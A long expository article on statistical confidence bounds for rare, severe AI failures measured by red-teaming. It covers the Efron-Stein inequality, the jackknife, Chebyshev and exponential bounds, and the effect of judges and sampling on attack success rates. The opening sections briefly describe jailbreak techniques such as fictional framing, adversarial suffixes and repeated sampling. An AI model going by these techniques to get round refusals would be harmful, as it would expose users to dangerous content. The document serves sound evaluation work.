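# Leave-one-out concentration bounds and confidence intervals for rare, severe AI failures

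## What does a red-team failure rate measure, and what would a confidence interval for it promise?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. With a language model, testers mostly do this by writing adversarial prompts, which request something the model ought to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. The requests are often presented as fiction or followed by a string of characters that an automated search has found to weaken refusals. Testers run the prompts, judge whether each output is harmful, and report the harmful share, called the attack success rate. AI companies publish such figures when they release a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a harmless-response rate of 94.67%, plus or minus 0.73 points, for single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model ran without a system prompt (the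 standing instructions that a product adds).

A good model fails rarely, so a tester often sees only a few failures or none, and has to say how high the true failure rate could still be. Leave-one-out concentration bounds, the best known of which is the Efron-Stein inequality, seem suited to this task. They are based on how much deleting or redrawing one observation changes a statistic. If no single observation can change it much, the statistic should stay close to its expected value. Whether this reasoning can support a confidence interval for rare, severe AI failures depends heavily on which quantity the interval is for.

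### Judges, populations and trials

The judge that labels an output may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model with a scoring prompt, or a person, and the choice can greatly affect the measured failure rate. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same outputs. On one set of 520 responses from the model Llama-3, the attack success rate was 1.9% with one classifier, 7.7% with another, and 5.0% with a human annotator's labels. Some judges return a grade, so the tester has to choose a cutoff. For one judge that scored from 1 to 5, a cutoff of 3 gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

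Judge errors weigh most when failures are rare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected value of the reported rate as

TPR · a + FPR · (1 − a),

where a is the true probability of a harmful output, TPR is the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless outputs. The reported rate will then average about 1.1%, eleven times the truth, and running more prompts will not bring it down. A confidence interval allows only for the luck of the draw, so the most it can bracket is the rate at which this particular judge flags outputs.

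A failure rate is also specific to a population of prompts. In the simplest model, the tester draws prompts independently from a stated population. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the US standards institute, distinguish performance on a fixed set of questions from performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST's announcement of that work, *New Report*, explains that intervals for the wider population are larger because they must account for the chance selection of test questions. A claim about untested prompts needs the larger interval, and it applies only to the population from which the test prompts were drawn. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for results on prompts that attacker models wrote to break earlier models, and cautions that the earlier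 models' scores on these prompts do not represent performance on real traffic. Real prompt sets also tend to contain groups of near-copies, which makes the independence assumption less plausible.

A failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal ten times and a harmful answer the eleventh. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to Llama-3.1-8B. When they took a single answer to each, with the random choice switched off, 1.6% of the queries produced a harmful output. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each, 74.0% of the queries produced at least one. Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that, in a published attack that took 392 samples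 per prompt, a prompt with a 1% chance of success on each sample has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

Published results do not always make the unit clear. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response worse than a standard refusal. That supports a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. Outside readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

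### Three quantities

Each trial consists of one random prompt from the population and one output. Let B = 1 if the judge labels the output harmful and B = 0 if not. The failure rate is p = P(B = 1), and its natural estimate is the share of sampled outputs labeled harmful.

Counting failures treats a rude joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent alike. To tell them apart, give each failure a severity S > 0 and define the severity of the whole trial as

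Y = B · S,

which is zero whenever the model behaves. Two further quantities follow. The exceedance rate at a threshold t is the probability that severity is above t, or P(Y > t) = p · P(S > t). The average severity is μ = E[Y], the expected harm per prompt. Because Y is zero unless there is a failure, it factors as

μ = p · E[S],

where E[S] is the mean severity of a failure.

The exceedance rate is a failure rate with a stricter definition of failure, so each trial still contributes a zero or a one. Many published rates are of this kind. For example, Angell and colleagues used a judge that returns one of five scores from 0 to 1, and they counted an output as harmful if it scored 0.75 or higher. With average severity, a single trial can contribute any amount that the severity scale allows. The examples here let S grow without limit because the difficulty arises when it does, but how far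 real scales extend is an empirical question.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of incidents in deployment. At a million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.3% means 3,000 expected incidents a day. Multiplying μ by the number of queries gives the expected total harm, which can differ by any factor between two models with the same failure rate.

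### Coverage, and why the upper end matters

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed rule computes from the data. Its coverage is the probability, over repeated samples, that the range contains the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, stress that coverage is a property of the rule. If the rule were applied to many fresh samples, 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. This does not imply that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The guarantee must hold whatever the true value is, because the tester does not know it. If coverage varies between populations, the rule can guarantee only the lowest coverage among the populations that the tester cannot rule out.

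An upper confidence bound is a one-sided confidence interval. It is a ceiling U, computed from the data, such that P(true value ≤ U) is at least 95%. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a ceiling close to 3/n. This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper-Pearson bound, the exact confidence bound for a proportion. Kaur applies it to 520 prompts with no failures, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, and gets 0.57%, or about one in 174.

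The textbook interval does much worse here. It takes the observed rate p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), assuming that averages follow a normal distribution. With no failures, p̂ and the square root are both zero, so the interval shrinks to a point, which would mean the test had proved the model perfect. When p̂ is close to 0 or 1, the interval can also extend below 0 or above 1. In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value 92.5% of the time. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports coverage consistently below 95% for the normal formula and almost always above 95% for Clopper-Pearson. Anthropic's child-safety results show both problems with the formula. One entry is 99.98% plus or minus 0.05 points, which extends past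 100%, and several perfect scores have no margin of error.

The upper end of the interval matters most for a safety decision. The lower end is often uninformative, since plain sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero for well-behaved models (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, 2026). Setting the upper end too low is also worse than setting it too high, because the first error lets a dangerous model out while the second delays a release. Kaur considers a regulator who treats the first error as a hundred times as bad as the second. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) also single out underestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

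Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, also take this one-sided form. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example whose top claim is that a company's coding agent has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over three months. If the agent handled a million prompts in those three months and any failure counted as unacceptable harm, the failure rate per prompt would have to be below about 1 in 10 billion. By Kaur's figures, a test with no failures needs 29,956 independent prompts to show that the rate is below even 1 in 10,000 per prompt.

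### Heavy tails

How well an average behaves depends on how fast large values become rare. The standard example of slow decay is the Pareto distribution,

P(S > s) = s^(−α) for s ≥ 1,

where α is the tail index. A smaller α means a heavier tail. If severities instead fell off exponentially, say as e^(−(s−1)), a failure of severity above 40 would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. Under a Pareto tail with α = 1.5 it is one failure in 253.

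The moments of S, that is, the expected values of its powers, come from a single integral. The density is α·s^(−α−1), so

E[Sᵏ] = ∫₁^∞ sᵏ · α·s^(−α−1) ds = α/(α − k) if k < α,

and the integral diverges if k ≥ α. With α = 2.5 the first two moments are finite and the third is infinite. With α = 1.5 only the mean survives. No Pareto distribution has a finite exponential moment (E[e^(λS)] is infinite for every λ > 0), which is the usual definition of a heavy tail.

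| | α = 2.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean severity of a failure, E[S] | 1.67 | 3 |
| Second moment, E[S²] | 5 | infinite |
| Share of failures with severity above 40 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| Share of E[S] that those failures supply | 0.4% | 16% |

In the right-hand column, the average severity is finite and modest, but the variance is infinite, so there is no finite standard error for the textbook interval to use. About a sixth of the mean comes from failures so rare that a tester who has found three failures has a 98.8% chance of having seen none of this kind. The failure rate does not depend on α.

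### Two samples of 1,000 prompts

Suppose a tester runs n = 1,000 independent prompts. In Sample A, no prompt produces a failure. In Sample B, three prompts produce failures with severities 1.2, 2 and 40, and the other 997 trials have Y = 0.

| Estimate | Sample A | Sample B | Sample B without the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Exceedance rate above 10 | 0 | 0.001 | 0 |
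| Average severity | 0 | 0.043 | 0.003 |

The leave-one-out difference is the change in an estimate when one observation is removed. For the failure rate, it can never exceed 1/n, or 0.001 here, because each trial adds at most 1 to the count of failures. The same limit holds for the exceedance rate. For average severity in Sample B, the difference is tiny for 999 of the 1,000 observations. Removing the remaining one, a prompt that scored 40, lowers the estimate by 0.04, which is more than nine-tenths of its value. If that prompt had scored 4,000, the difference would have been 4.

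We therefore need to know for which of the three quantities (failure rate, exceedance rate, average severity) insensitivity to any one observation justifies an upper confidence bound with a stated coverage. In sample B, the leave-one-out differences are at least a warning about average severity. In sample A, there is no warning because every difference is zero for all three estimates. Yet a model that fails on one prompt in 1,000 would produce a sample like A 37% of the time, however severe its failures are.

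## What do leave-one-out inequalities say about variance?

Removing one prompt from Sample B lowers the estimated average severity by more than 90%. The Efron-Stein inequality uses changes of this kind to bound a statistic's variance, which is the expected squared distance between the statistic and its mean. The inequality applies to any finite-variance statistic of independent observations.

### The inequality

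Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent observations and let Z = f(X₁, …, Xₙ) be a statistic. In a red-team test, Xᵢ would be the i-th prompt with the model's output and its severity. For each i, draw a fresh observation X′ᵢ from the distribution of Xᵢ, independently of everything else, and let Z′ᵢ be the value of the statistic with X′ᵢ in place of Xᵢ. The replacement form of the inequality is

Var(Z) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(Z − Z′ᵢ)²].

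The removal form uses a quantity Zᵢ that depends only on the other n − 1 observations, usually the same statistic recomputed without Xᵢ:

Var(Z) ≤ Σᵢ E[(Z − Zᵢ)²].

Both inequalities have the form Var(Z) ≤ E[V], where the variance proxy V is the sum of squared leave-one-out differences, multiplied by ½ in the replacement version.

*The Jackknife Estimate of Variance* (Efron and Stein, 1981) proved the original result for identically distributed observations and symmetric statistics, whose value does not depend on the order of the observations. *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics* (Steele, 1986) proved the replacement form for any function of the observations. Most textbooks now call Steele's version the Efron-Stein inequality.

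### The proof

Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, prove the result by revealing the observations one at a time. Write Eᵢ[Z] for the expected value of Z once X₁, …, Xᵢ are known, so that E₀[Z] = E[Z] and Eₙ[Z] = Z. The martingale difference

Δᵢ = Eᵢ[Z] − Eᵢ₋₁[Z]

is the revision to the forecast of Z when Xᵢ becomes known. The revisions add up to the whole gap between the statistic and its expected value:

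Z − E[Z] = Δ₁ + … + Δₙ.

Now square both sides and take expectations. The cross terms vanish. If i < j, then Δᵢ is already a fixed number when the first j − 1 observations are known, while Δⱼ still has an expected value of zero, so E[ΔᵢΔⱼ] = 0. This leaves

Var(Z) = Σᵢ E[Δᵢ²],

which holds whether or not the observations are independent.

Independence enters at the next step. Let E⁽ⁱ⁾[Z] be the average of Z over Xᵢ alone, with all the other observations held fixed. If Xᵢ carries no information about the later observations, averaging E⁽ⁱ⁾[Z] over them gives Eᵢ₋₁[Z], the forecast before Xᵢ was known. Therefore

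Δᵢ = Eᵢ[Z − E⁽ⁱ⁾[Z]].

Jensen's inequality, in the case needed here, states that the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. Applied to Δᵢ, it gives Δᵢ² ≤ Eᵢ[(Z − E⁽ⁱ⁾[Z])²]. Taking expectations and summing over i,

Var(Z) ≤ Σᵢ E[(Z − E⁽ⁱ⁾[Z])²].

Each term on the right is the variance of Z when only Xᵢ varies, averaged over the other observations. For two independent draws A and A′ from one distribution, Var(A) = ½ E[(A − A′)²]. With the other observations fixed, Z and Z′ᵢ are two such draws, so this identity gives the replacement form. The removal form follows because Var(A) ≤ E[(A − a)²] for any constant a, and Zᵢ is constant when only Xᵢ varies.

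### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires independent observations and a finite second moment, E[Z²] < ∞. *Efron-Stein Inequality*, a machine-checked proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, requires the same two conditions, plus the technical condition that f be measurable. The observations may have different distributions, and f need not be smooth or bounded.

The inequality also depends on how the replacements are drawn. Baslingker and Virág (2026), in *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs*, start from an equivalent statement: the expected squared change in a statistic when all n observations are replaced is at most the sum of the expected squared changes when they are replaced one after another. They show that this still holds when each replacement depends on the original, provided that swapping the two leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the replacement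 merely has the same distribution as the original, the inequality can fail by a factor of n. In their counterexample, the observations are random angles, the statistic is the sine of their sum, and every replacement rotates an angle by the same small amount, so the n small changes in the statistic add up in the same direction. A tester who altered every prompt by one fixed rule, instead of drawing new prompts, could underestimate the fluctuation for the same reason.

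### The sample mean

The failure rate, the exceedance rate and the average severity all have a sample mean as their natural estimate. Let Z be the mean of Y₁, …, Yₙ, each with variance σ². Redrawing one observation changes the mean by (Yᵢ − Y′ᵢ)/n, and the expected square of this change is 2σ²/n². Half the sum over n observations is

½ · n · 2σ²/n² = σ²/n,

which is exactly the variance of a sample mean. The replacement form is therefore an equality here.

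In the removal form, let Zᵢ be the mean of the other n − 1 observations. Then Z − Zᵢ = (Yᵢ − Zᵢ)/n. Since Yᵢ and Zᵢ are independent, the variance of Yᵢ − Zᵢ is σ² + σ²/(n − 1) = nσ²/(n − 1), so each squared difference (Z − Zᵢ)² has an expected value of σ²/(n(n − 1)). The expected sum of these squared differences is σ²/(n − 1). With 1,000 prompts, this is 0.1% above the true variance of Z, σ²/n.

So for these three estimates the inequality adds nothing to the textbook formula σ²/n, and the tester still doesn't know σ².

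### The jackknife

The jackknife replaces the unknown expectation with a calculation on the sample. Recompute the statistic n times, leaving out a different observation each time, and let Z̄ be the average of the results Z₁, …, Zₙ. The jackknife estimate of variance is

V̂ = ((n − 1)/n) · Σᵢ (Zᵢ − Z̄)²,

and its square root is the jackknife standard error. Efron and Gong (1983), in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*, credit the method to the statistician John Tukey, who introduced it in 1958. Its attraction is that the same recipe applies to correlations and many other statistics for which σ²/n is the wrong formula. It does not suit every statistic: for the sample median, Efron and Gong warn, the linear approximation behind the jackknife is very poor.

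For a sample mean, the jackknife gives the usual variance estimate. Leaving out Yᵢ moves the mean by |Yᵢ − Ȳ|/(n − 1), where Ȳ is the mean of the whole sample. The squares of these changes sum to s²/(n − 1), where s² = Σᵢ(Yᵢ − Ȳ)²/(n − 1) is the sample variance. Multiplying by (n − 1)/n gives V̂ = s²/n. The expected value of s² is σ², so V̂ is correct on average.

For other statistics V̂ tends to be too high on average, and this is what Efron and Stein set out to prove. Their theorem concerns the sum Σᵢ(Zᵢ − Z̄)² without the factor (n − 1)/n, and its conclusion is that the expected sum is at least the variance of the same statistic computed from n − 1 observations. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a thesis on randomized matrix algorithms, derives this from Steele's inequality in a few lines. Apply the replacement form to the statistic of the first n − 1 observations, and use the spare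 observation Xₙ as the fresh draw each time. Putting Xₙ in the place of Xⱼ produces the statistic with Xⱼ left out, which is Zⱼ. The bound becomes

½ Σⱼ E[(Zₙ − Zⱼ)²], with j running from 1 to n − 1.

All pairs of leave-one-out values have the same distribution, so averaging over the pairs turns this into the expected value of Σᵢ(Zᵢ − Z̄)². The factor (n − 1)/n adjusts the result from n − 1 observations to n. This is exact when the variance is proportional to 1/n, as it is for a mean, but the theorem does not cover the adjustment in general.

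The upward bias comes from interactions between observations. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair coins that land on +1 or −1, and let Z = X₁X₂. The variance of Z is 1. Redrawing one coin flips the sign of Z half the time, which changes it by 2, so the expected squared change is 2. Half the sum over the two coins is 2, twice the true variance. Bousquet and Houdré (2020), in *Iterated Jackknives And Two-Sided Variance Inequalities*, show that this pattern is general. Any statistic with finite variance splits into uncorrelated parts that depend on single observations, on pairs, on triples and so on. If these parts have variances v₁, v₂, v₃, …, then

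Var(Z) = v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + …, while E[V] = v₁ + 2v₂ + 3v₃ + …

with V in the replacement form.

The excess can be large. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, a 2016 simulation study of regression, the jackknife variance of a least-squares coefficient was 10–15% too high with one predictor for every ten observations, and 2 to 2.5 times too high with one for every two. Such an overestimate is conservative because it widens confidence intervals. A sample mean has no interactions, so v₂ and all later terms are zero, and an interval for average severity is not widened in this way.

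### From a variance to an interval

Chebyshev's inequality converts a variance into a confidence interval without any assumption about the shape of the distribution:

P(|Z − E[Z]| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z)/t².

*Least Squares and the Efron-Stein Inequality* (Hirshberg, 2025) sets the right-hand side to δ and solves for t, which gives a half-width of √(Var(Z)/δ). The interval Z ± √(Var(Z)/δ) therefore contains E[Z] with probability at least 1 − δ. It remains valid if we replace Var(Z) with any upper bound on it, such as the Efron-Stein bound. If Z is biased, E[Z] is not the quantity the tester wants, but a sample mean is unbiased.

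The price of assuming so little is width, and it rises steeply with the confidence level.

| Confidence level | Half-width by Chebyshev, in standard deviations | Half-width for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.47 | 1.96 |
| 99% | 10 | 2.58 |
| 99.99% | 100 | 3.89 |

Because the standard deviation of a mean shrinks as 1/√n, a tester who uses Chebyshev at the 95% level needs 5.2 times as many prompts to get an interval as narrow as the normal one. For a ceiling alone there is a slightly better one-sided version, the Chebyshev-Cantelli inequality:

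P(E[Z] − Z ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z)/(Var(Z) + t²).

It puts the 95% upper confidence bound at Z plus 4.36 standard deviations, compared with 1.64 for a normal distribution. Some distributions attain these limits, so tighter ones require more information than the variance. Exponential versions of Efron-Stein give much narrower intervals at high confidence, but they need stronger conditions on the leave-one-out differences.

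### Sample B

The severities in Sample B have a mean of 0.0432 and a sample variance of 1.605, so the jackknife standard error is √(1.605/1,000), or about 0.040. Here are the resulting 95% intervals for average severity, with and without the prompt that scored 40.

| | Sample B | Sample B without the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Jackknife standard error | 0.040 | 0.0023 |
| Normal interval | −0.035 to 0.122 | −0.001 to 0.008 |
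| Chebyshev interval with the jackknife variance | −0.136 to 0.222 | −0.007 to 0.014 |

Severity cannot be negative, so the lower ends of the intervals are uninformative. The upper ends depend almost entirely on one prompt, which accounts for 99.6% of the jackknife variance. If the tester had not drawn that prompt, both intervals would have ended far below 0.043, and nothing in the remaining data would have indicated a problem. The wider Chebyshev interval would not have helped much, because its width is a multiple of the standard error, which would have shrunk by a factor of 17.

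### The expected V and the estimated V

The theorem bounds Var(Z) by E[V], a fixed number that depends on the unknown distribution. The jackknife computes V̂ from one sample, and V̂ can be far below its expected value. Chebyshev's guarantee holds for an interval built on the true variance or anything larger, so it does not carry over to an interval built on V̂.

The gap appears even when the population has finite variance. Suppose 1% of prompts produce a failure of severity 1, one prompt in 10,000 produces a failure of severity 1,000, and the rest produce none. The average severity is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. For the mean of 1,000 independent prompts, the true variance is almost exactly 0.1. About 90.5% of samples contain no severe failure. They typically contain around ten mild ones, so V̂ comes out near 0.00001, too low by a factor of 10,000. The other 9.5% contain at least one severe failure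 and give a V̂ of about 1 or more. Averaged over all samples, V̂ equals 0.1, which matches the theory, but no single sample gives a value near 0.1.

With the true variance, the Chebyshev interval has a half-width of 1.41 and contains the true average severity, 0.11, in more than 99% of samples. With V̂ instead, a typical interval is 0.010 ± 0.014, so its upper end is 0.024. Intervals computed this way have a nominal coverage of 95% but contain the true average in fewer than 10% of samples.

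Even for well-behaved data, the guarantee about averages applies to the variance, not to its square root, the standard error, which an interval uses. Efron and Gong report a sampling experiment with a trimmed mean (an average that leaves out the most extreme values) of 15 normal observations. The true standard error was 0.286. The jackknife standard errors averaged 0.280, slightly too low, with a standard deviation of 0.084. Those figures imply that the squared standard errors averaged about 0.0855, above the true variance of 0.0818.

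A tester would need a proof that V̂ approaches the true variance as the sample grows. *On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) proves this for a class of network statistics, after noting that convergence in expectation gives a researcher no information about the estimate from one network. For a sample mean with finite variance, the law of large numbers ensures that s² approaches σ², but it doesn't give the number of prompts needed. In the example above, 1,000 are far too few. With a Pareto tail index of 1.5, σ² is infinite and the theorem gives no finite bound. The jackknife still returns a finite standard error, since every finite sample has a finite s².

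A tester can avoid estimating V if there is a known limit on how far one observation can move the statistic. Suppose that redrawing Xᵢ never changes Z by more than cᵢ. In the removal form, choose Zᵢ halfway between the largest and smallest values that Z can take as Xᵢ varies. Then |Z − Zᵢ| is at most cᵢ/2, and

Var(Z) ≤ ¼ Σᵢ cᵢ².

*Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation* (Devroye, 1991) proves the same bound from the martingale differences. For a failure rate, cᵢ = 1/n, so the variance is at most 1/(4n) whatever the model does. This bound is loose for rare failures. If the failure probability p is 0.001, the bound is about 250 times the true variance. For average severity, a finite cᵢ exists only if the severity scale has a maximum.

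## What must hold before leave-one-out stability gives exponential tail bounds?

A Chebyshev interval has half-width √(Var(Z)/δ), so it becomes ten times as wide when the permitted error rate δ falls by a factor of 100. Exponential bounds widen much more slowly, roughly with the logarithm of 1/δ.

### From variances to exponentials

A limit on the variance still allows rare, large jumps. Suppose Z equals 1/√δ with probability δ and 0 otherwise. Its variance is just under 1 however small δ is, so a tail bound that uses only the variance has to allow for a jump of size 1/√δ with probability δ.

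Markov's inequality shows how to rule such jumps out. If D = Z − E[Z] is the deviation and φ is a positive increasing function, then

P(D ≥ t) ≤ E[φ(D)]/φ(t).

Squaring gives Chebyshev's inequality (applied to the size of D). A higher power k gives a width proportional to δ^(−1/k), provided that the k-th moment is finite. The exponential function φ(t) = e^(λt) gives

P(D ≥ t) ≤ e^(−λt) · E[e^(λD)] for every λ > 0,

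and choosing the best λ gives Chernoff's bound. The factor E[e^(λD)] is the moment generating function. It is extremely sensitive to jumps. With δ = 1/10,000, the jump in the example has size 100 and adds about 10³⁹ to the moment generating function at λ = 1, so even a generous limit on that function excludes it.

A statistic is sub-Gaussian with variance factor v if log E[e^(λD)] ≤ λ²v/2 for every λ, with equality for a normal distribution of variance v. Taking λ = t/v gives

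P(D ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t²/(2v)).

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives a width of √(2v·log(1/δ)). Moving from 95% to 99.99% confidence raises this width from 2.45√v to 4.29√v, while the Chebyshev width grows more than twentyfold. Some statistics satisfy only the weaker sub-gamma condition, log E[e^(λD)] ≤ λ²v/(2(1 − cλ)) for 0 < λ < 1/c. Their width has an extra term, c·log(1/δ).

The slow growth helps most when many bounds must hold at once. Chatterjee (2005), in *Concentration Inequalities with Exchangeable Pairs*, attributes much of the theoretical importance of exponential bounds to this use: if each of n events has probability at most e^(−cn), the chance that any of them happens is at most n·e^(−cn), which is still tiny. Suppose a tester wants a separate ceiling for every combination of 16 policy areas and seven languages, with 95% confidence that all of them hold. Each of the 112 ceilings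 then needs an error rate of 0.05/112. Compared with a single 95% ceiling, this makes a Chebyshev-Cantelli ceiling about 11 times as wide and a sub-Gaussian one 1.6 times as wide. Chatterjee also warns that the numbers calculated from concentration bounds are often bad.

An upper confidence bound on the true value depends on the lower tail of the estimate Z. If P(Z ≤ E[Z] − t) is at most δ, then Z + t is an upper confidence bound for E[Z] with coverage of at least 1 − δ. For an average of non-negative severities, the upper and lower tails can behave very differently.

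### The entropy method

Boucheron and colleagues derive exponential bounds by a route that parallels the proof of the Efron-Stein inequality. In place of variance they use the entropy of a positive random variable W,

Ent(W) = E[W log W] − E[W]·log E[W].

For independent observations, entropy has the same useful property as variance: the total is at most the sum of the expected contributions from single observations. With W = e^(λZ),

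Ent(e^(λZ)) ≤ Σᵢ E[Ent⁽ⁱ⁾(e^(λZ))],

where Ent⁽ⁱ⁾ is the entropy when only Xᵢ varies. The link to the moment generating function comes from differentiating:

d/dλ [(1/λ)·log E[e^(λD)]] = Ent(e^(λZ)) / (λ²·E[e^(λZ)]).

Suppose the ratio Ent(e^(λZ))/E[e^(λZ)] is at most λ²v/2. Then the derivative is at most v/2, and integrating from zero gives log E[e^(λD)] ≤ λ²v/2, so Z is sub-Gaussian. The remaining step is to use the leave-one-out differences to limit each observation's contribution.

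### McDiarmid's inequality: bounded differences

The simplest condition is the fixed limit cᵢ on how far redrawing Xᵢ can move Z. McDiarmid's inequality, also known as the bounded differences inequality, then gives

P(Z − E[Z] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σᵢcᵢ²),

and the same bound for the lower tail. By Chatterjee's account, Schechtman and also Shamir and Spencer observed it as a consequence of an older inequality for martingales, and McDiarmid's expository work made it popular.

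The proof uses Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the entropy ratio of a variable in an interval of length c by c²λ²/8. When only Xᵢ varies, Z lies in an interval of length cᵢ, so the contributions add up to at most λ²v/2, with v = ¼Σᵢcᵢ². Bounded differences therefore give exponential tails with the same v that bounded the variance in the previous section.

For average severity on a scale that ends at M, cᵢ = M/n. Without a maximum, the inequality gives no bound.

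McDiarmid's inequality often gives a loose bound because, as Chatterjee points out, the limits cᵢ need not reflect the typical size of the differences. Boucheron and colleagues give an example in which it fails completely. Let Z be the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix whose entries are independent and random between −1 and 1. A single entry can change Z a lot in some matrices, so Σᵢcᵢ² grows with the size of the matrix, but the entries cannot all have a large effect in the same matrix. Let Zᵢ be the lowest value that Z can take as entry i varies. The sum Σᵢ(Z − Zᵢ)² is at most 16 for a matrix of any size, and a limit on this sum is enough for an exponential upper tail bound: P(Z − E[Z] > t) ≤ e^(−t²/32).

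### Self-bounding functions: Poisson-like tails

Rare failures call for a bound that shrinks with the expected number of failures. A non-negative statistic Z is self-bounding if there are quantities Zᵢ, each computed without Xᵢ, such that

0 ≤ Z − Zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and Σᵢ(Z − Zᵢ) ≤ Z.

The count of failures N = B₁ + … + Bₙ satisfies both conditions. Deleting a prompt lowers the count by 1 if it was a failure and by 0 otherwise, so these drops add up to N. The number of distinct kinds of failure in the sample is also self-bounding. Deleting a prompt lowers that number by 1 only if the prompt was the sole example of its kind, and each kind has at most one sole example, so the drops add up to at most the number of kinds.

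Since each difference lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than the difference itself. The sum of squares is therefore at most Z, and Efron-Stein gives Var(Z) ≤ E[Z]. The exponential version has the same form. Boucheron and colleagues prove that the moment generating function of D is at most that of a centered Poisson variable with mean E[Z], which implies

P(Z ≥ E[Z] + t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2E[Z] + 2t/3)),

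P(Z ≤ E[Z] − t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2E[Z])) for t up to E[Z].

Their proof starts from a bound on the entropy in terms of leave-one-out differences:

Ent(e^(λZ)) ≤ Σᵢ E[e^(λZ)·φ(−λ(Z − Zᵢ))], where φ(x) = eˣ − x − 1.

Because φ is convex and φ(0) = 0, each term is at most (Z − Zᵢ)·φ(−λ)·e^(λZ) when Z − Zᵢ is between 0 and 1. Summing over i, the second condition bounds the sum of the differences by Z. The resulting inequality involves only the moment generating function and its derivative, and integrating it gives the Poisson formula.

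The variance factor for the count of failures N is np, whereas McDiarmid's inequality uses n/4, which is far too large when failures are rare. The unsimplified Poisson bound for the lower tail also gives P(N = 0) ≤ e^(−np), and setting the right side to 0.05 recovers the ceiling of about 3/n on p.

The total of severity scores between 0 and 1 is self-bounding for the same reason as the count. If the scores have a larger known maximum M, the tester can divide each one by M first. A looser definition drops the limit of 1 on each difference and requires only that Σᵢ(Z − Zᵢ)² ≤ aZ + b for fixed a and b. This also gives an exponential upper tail bound, but the scores still need a maximum, because a single score Y with Y² > aY + b can violate the condition.

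### The exponential Efron-Stein inequality: a random V

The results so far put a sure limit on the sum of squared differences, either a constant or a multiple of Z. The exponential Efron-Stein inequality, which Boucheron and colleagues first published in 2003, allows the sum to be random. Let

V⁺ = Σᵢ E′[(Z − Z′ᵢ)₊²],

where E′ averages over the fresh draws only and the subscript + means that negative differences count as zero. The expected value of V⁺ is the replacement-form Efron-Stein bound. For positive λ and θ with λθ < 1,

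log E[e^(λD)] ≤ (λθ/(1 − λθ)) · log E[e^(λV⁺/θ)],

provided that the right-hand side is finite. Fluctuations of the statistic are thus under exponential control whenever its variance proxy is.

The proof first bounds the entropy of e^(λZ) by λ²·E[V⁺·e^(λZ)]. This expression mixes two dependent quantities, and V⁺ might be largest exactly where Z is. A duality formula for entropy separates them. For any W with a finite exponential moment,

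E[W·e^(λZ)] ≤ E[e^(λZ)]·log E[e^W] + Ent(e^(λZ)).

With W = λV⁺/θ, an entropy term appears on both sides of the inequality. Moving it to the left leaves a factor of 1 − λθ, and integrating the resulting inequality completes the derivation. If V⁺ never exceeds a constant c, letting θ shrink to zero gives P(D ≥ t) ≤ e^(−t²/(4c)), a sub-Gaussian bound with variance factor 2c.

The condition is stricter than it looks, because V⁺ contains squares. For the mean of n severity scores,

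V⁺ = (1/n²)·Σᵢ E′[(Yᵢ − Y′ᵢ)₊²],

and a large score Yᵢ contributes about Yᵢ²/n². A finite exponential moment for V⁺ therefore requires E[e^(sY²)] to be finite for some s > 0, which holds exactly when the scores are sub-Gaussian. Exponentially distributed scores already fail this test. Yet their average does have exponential tails, as a direct application of Chernoff's bound shows, because E[e^(λY)] is finite for small λ. For averages, then, the condition on V⁺ is sufficient but not necessary.

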